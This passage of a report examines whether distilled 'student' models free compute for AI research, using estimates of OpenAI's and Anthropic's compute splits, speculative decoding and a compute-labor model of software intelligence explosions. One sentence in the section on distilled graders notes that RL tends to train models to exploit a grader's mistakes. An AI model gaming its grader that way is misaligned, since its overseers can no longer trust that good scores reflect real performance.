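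Demand has grown fast enough to absorb very large savings. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold per year, both at Google and across all providers. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand outgrows capacity by a factor of 2.9 each year, slightly more than the whole saving in the example. Epoch AI suggests that smaller, more efficient models allowed token use to grow so quickly. If so, much of the saving has already gone into serving more requests.

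The gap may be smaller now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 result that capacity for agents' work is growing 4.6-fold a year, on a measure that includes memory and communication between chips. Token counts are also a rough guide to demand, because they don't show which models produced the tokens.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

The even split in the example matches OpenAI's in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The other figures come from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, its breakdown of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last column shows how much R&D compute would grow if serving compute fell by 64%, as in the example, and the company moved all the savings to R&D.

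| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share | Possible growth in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 23% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 42% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third | under 33% | up to about 32% |

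The last row assumes that everything Anthropic did not spend on customers went to R&D. The other figures are approximate too. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include projections, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Anthropic's 2025 figures are also projections. Both companies already served many customers with small models, so the saving in the example would have to be in addition to what those models had saved.

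The two companies' splits moved in opposite directions. OpenAI spent more on R&D compute, but R&D's share of its compute spending fell. Epoch AI reports that this R&D spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Serving costs must have grown about fivefold for the split to become even. Epoch AI estimates that serving cost OpenAI about $4 billion, or two thirds of its revenue, from August to December 2025 alone.

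At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to serving fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cheaper serving could have caused this, but so could faster growth in research spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold per year, according to Epoch AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It could therefore pay for a lot of research without saving anything on serving.

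New chips also matter much more to Anthropic's plans than savings on serving do. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, cutting serving compute by 64% would save less than $4 billion a year. It has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run for up to 20 years.

### Where the savings go

Companies' statements about shortages suggest that savings on serving often go to other customers first. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of the interview, shows that Anthropic can use the same compute for model development, internal work or customers. If research already has its minimum and customers are facing usage limits, a cheaper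 model may simply let the company relax those limits. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had reduced quotas at peak hours.

*The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company is passing up some opportunities because it lacks computing power. The commentator saanyaojha writes in *The Compute Crunch* that OpenAI also shelved Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute. These examples show that OpenAI moves compute between uses when it runs short, but not that any of the freed compute went to research.

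When OpenAI announced its more efficient GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it said it was passing the gains on to customers. It did not mention distillation or moving compute to research. None of these filings, estimates or statements shows that compute saved by a distilled model went to R&D. To show that, a company would have to publish its serving compute before and after a distilled model replaced a larger one, and how it used the difference.

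Cheaper serving can also free chips that the model's developer doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI considers it likely that OpenAI's reported capacity leaves out the chips Microsoft uses for this. A cheaper distilled model in one of those products would free Microsoft's chips, and OpenAI would not automatically get to use them. But a company can also expand research by renting compute from others, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

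### Why one saving gives a step

Even if the company in the example moves the whole saving to research, its R&D compute rises by 64% only once. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, roughly tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company growing that fast would have reached the same level of R&D compute without the saving after

$$\frac{\ln 1.64}{\ln 3}=0.45\text{ years}$$

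or a little over five months. After the step, its compute continues to triple each year. The company stays about five months ahead of where it would have been, but the lead doesn't grow. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power actually quadrupled each year, and at that rate the step is worth about four months.

Each further cut of the same proportion frees less compute for R&D. A second cut of 64% would reduce serving from 18 units to 6.5 and raise R&D from 82 to 93.5. If compute triples each year, that increase is worth another month and a half. If serving became free, R&D would have all 100 units, twice what it started with, for a total lead of less than eight months.

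This limit applies when traffic stays the same. When traffic grows rapidly, companies need new savings just to avoid taking compute away from research. Suppose traffic grows tenfold in a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the rates Epoch AI found. Without any savings, the company would need 500 units for serving but would have only 340 in all. It would have to ration access, raise prices or use more efficient models. Distillation may then be worth much more to research than five months, because it keeps serving from using up research compute. But it still makes R&D compute grow faster than the company's total supply of chips only while the share going to research is rising.

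More R&D compute could also lead to faster growth by producing methods that make later research more productive, or by allowing repeated rounds of search and distillation, each starting from a better model. Those gains would depend on what the research found and could continue after the saving on serving had run out.

### Students as research tools

Final training runs take up 10 to 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If student models can do some of this work, they might save more compute in research than they do by serving customers.

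AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a rough idea of how much compute distillation could free. It projects that the leading company in 2027 will use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, 5 to 10% for running AI researchers and no more than about 20% for serving customers. If student models generated all the synthetic data with a fifth of the compute, they would free 16% of the company's total. Cutting the compute used to serve customers by 64%, as in the example, would free at most 13%. These shares are forecasts, and companies have not published such detailed breakdowns.

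Small models can probably write useful training data. In the experiments with 11 teachers, traces from QwQ-32B produced better students than traces from a 235B model. But all of those students had 14B parameters or fewer, so the result provides little evidence about training a frontier model.

Much of the computation in RL goes into generating attempts. A larger model that needs to learn from its own attempts can't simply use a student's, but the student can help it generate them faster. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Distillation suits the draft model well because it trains a small model to predict what the large one would generate. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple generation speed at a given batch size and raise total throughput,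 including prompt processing, by 1.6 to 2 times. The method helps only when reading the weights from memory limits speed, so the benefit shrinks with large batches.

A company can also run RL on a small model and distill the result into a larger one. In the same-family scaling experiments, larger students learned from smaller teachers that had been through RL, and outscored their teachers. A small model's attempts take little compute, so researchers could try many reward schemes. But RL on a small model can't find strategies the model is too weak to carry out.

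Distilled models could also do the grading in RL, which can require millions of judgments. A distilled grader uses less compute per judgment but is not necessarily more reliable. This is a serious drawback because RL tends to train models to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Small models are also useful for testing ideas before a large run, but the results can be misleading. Going by the results of Li, Yue and colleagues, a company that tested long reasoning traces only on a 1.5B student would wrongly reject them for a 32B one. Students can also be poor subjects for RL experiments, because they may already have learned from a teacher what the experiment is supposed to discover. For a similar reason, DeepSeek ran one of its RL tests on a base model that predated the first reasoning models.

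### If few new chips arrive

The saving from distillation would matter more if a shortage, export controls or a deliberate slowdown left companies with few new chips. If compute grew by only 20% per year, it would take 2.7 years to match the 64% increase in the example.

Students would also let existing chips serve many more people. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model if requests were short, and 500 million if they were very long. Students that cost a fifth as much per token could generate five times as many on the same chips. Epoch AI expects that in a compute shortage, the price of the largest models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones, leaving the largest for valuable work such as coding.

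Better teachers would be harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run with ten times the computation would take between two and a half and four and a half years on the same chips. The company could give the run more chips instead. If it used the freed compute to expand R&D to 82 units and raised the final run's share of R&D from 10% to 40%, the run would get 33 units instead of 5. But it could do this only once, and experiments would get 49 units, barely more than the previous 45. Chips that served customers may also be spread across many data centers, while a large training run works best on chips with fast connections between them.

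Distillation also saves compute within R&D, as Qwen's comparison with RL showed, but only after some model has learned the skill being taught. If teachers stopped improving, students would keep getting closer to them for a while and then slow down. Further progress would have to come from better algorithms or from RL on the models companies already had.

Followers might do better than leaders here, because they can skip experiments that others have already done. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs, which should be higher at companies that copy. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation, had the highest share of the three companies, at 22.6%, but much of that may have gone to its video models. Excluding the video models' training runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the total still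 includes video research. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and all the estimates have wide margins of error, so this is weak evidence that distillation saves followers much experimentation.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

How much extra R&D compute would speed up progress depends on whether research is mainly short of compute or of good researchers. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

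$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labor by people or AI. $\alpha$ is the weight on compute, which the research group Forethought sets to 0.5. $\rho$ measures how well one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is below 0, fixed compute caps the pace of progress, however many researchers there are.

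Epoch AI has argued that such a ceiling could stop AI from speeding up its own development without new chips. It cited a study of US manufacturing whose estimate corresponds to a $\rho$ of −0.4, but acknowledged that there was no good estimate for AI research. With that value, unlimited labor would make progress only about six times as fast as today. Forethought thinks $\rho$ is more likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher.

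The table uses the formula to compare these views. All numbers are multiples of today's pace.

| Change | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% more R&D compute | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 5 times the research labor | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times the research labor | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited research labor | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The disagreement hardly matters for the compute that students could free. That compute speeds up progress by about 27% in each case, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The disagreement becomes important only with an enormous increase in labor, such as millions of AI researchers. Students could contribute to that increase by making each AI researcher cheaper to run, if they were good enough at research.

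The weight of 0.5 on compute matters more for distillation. If compute is already the scarcer input, its weight should be higher. With a weight of 0.8 and a $\rho$ of 0, 64% more compute would speed up progress by 49%, while five times the labor would speed it up by only 38%. In AI 2027's forecast, experiments also use several times as much compute as the AI researchers who design them. Even if distillation meant those researchers needed no compute to run, it would save at most 10% of the company's compute.

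Forethought gives several reasons to think that research will be less limited by compute than manufacturing is by machinery. Estimates of $\rho$ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working when one input becomes plentiful. Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times.

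Forethought also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments, which can grow without new chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Skeptics reply that the important experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training runs. If each of these needs 1% of a company's compute, the company can never run more than 100 at once, however efficient its algorithms become.

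Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of experiments near that size must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument that such experiments are not the only source of progress. But companies also hired many more researchers and ran many more small experiments over the same period, which could have offset the effect of running fewer large ones.

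If large experiments are the bottleneck for progress, students help mainly by freeing compute from serving. In the example, the company could run 82 experiments at a time instead of 50, if each took one unit. Using students as small test models would help much less, because their results might not carry over to larger models. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, these test models become much more useful.

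Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, even with compute bottlenecks. It defines such an explosion as progress equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, in less than a year and without new hardware. In a separate report, Forethought identifies training time as the other main obstacle, since each new generation of models could take months to train. Distillation shortens the wait for a good small model once a teacher exists, and training specialists in parallel before merging them can shorten the RL stage. Neither removes the need to pretrain a new base model when the old one reaches its limits.
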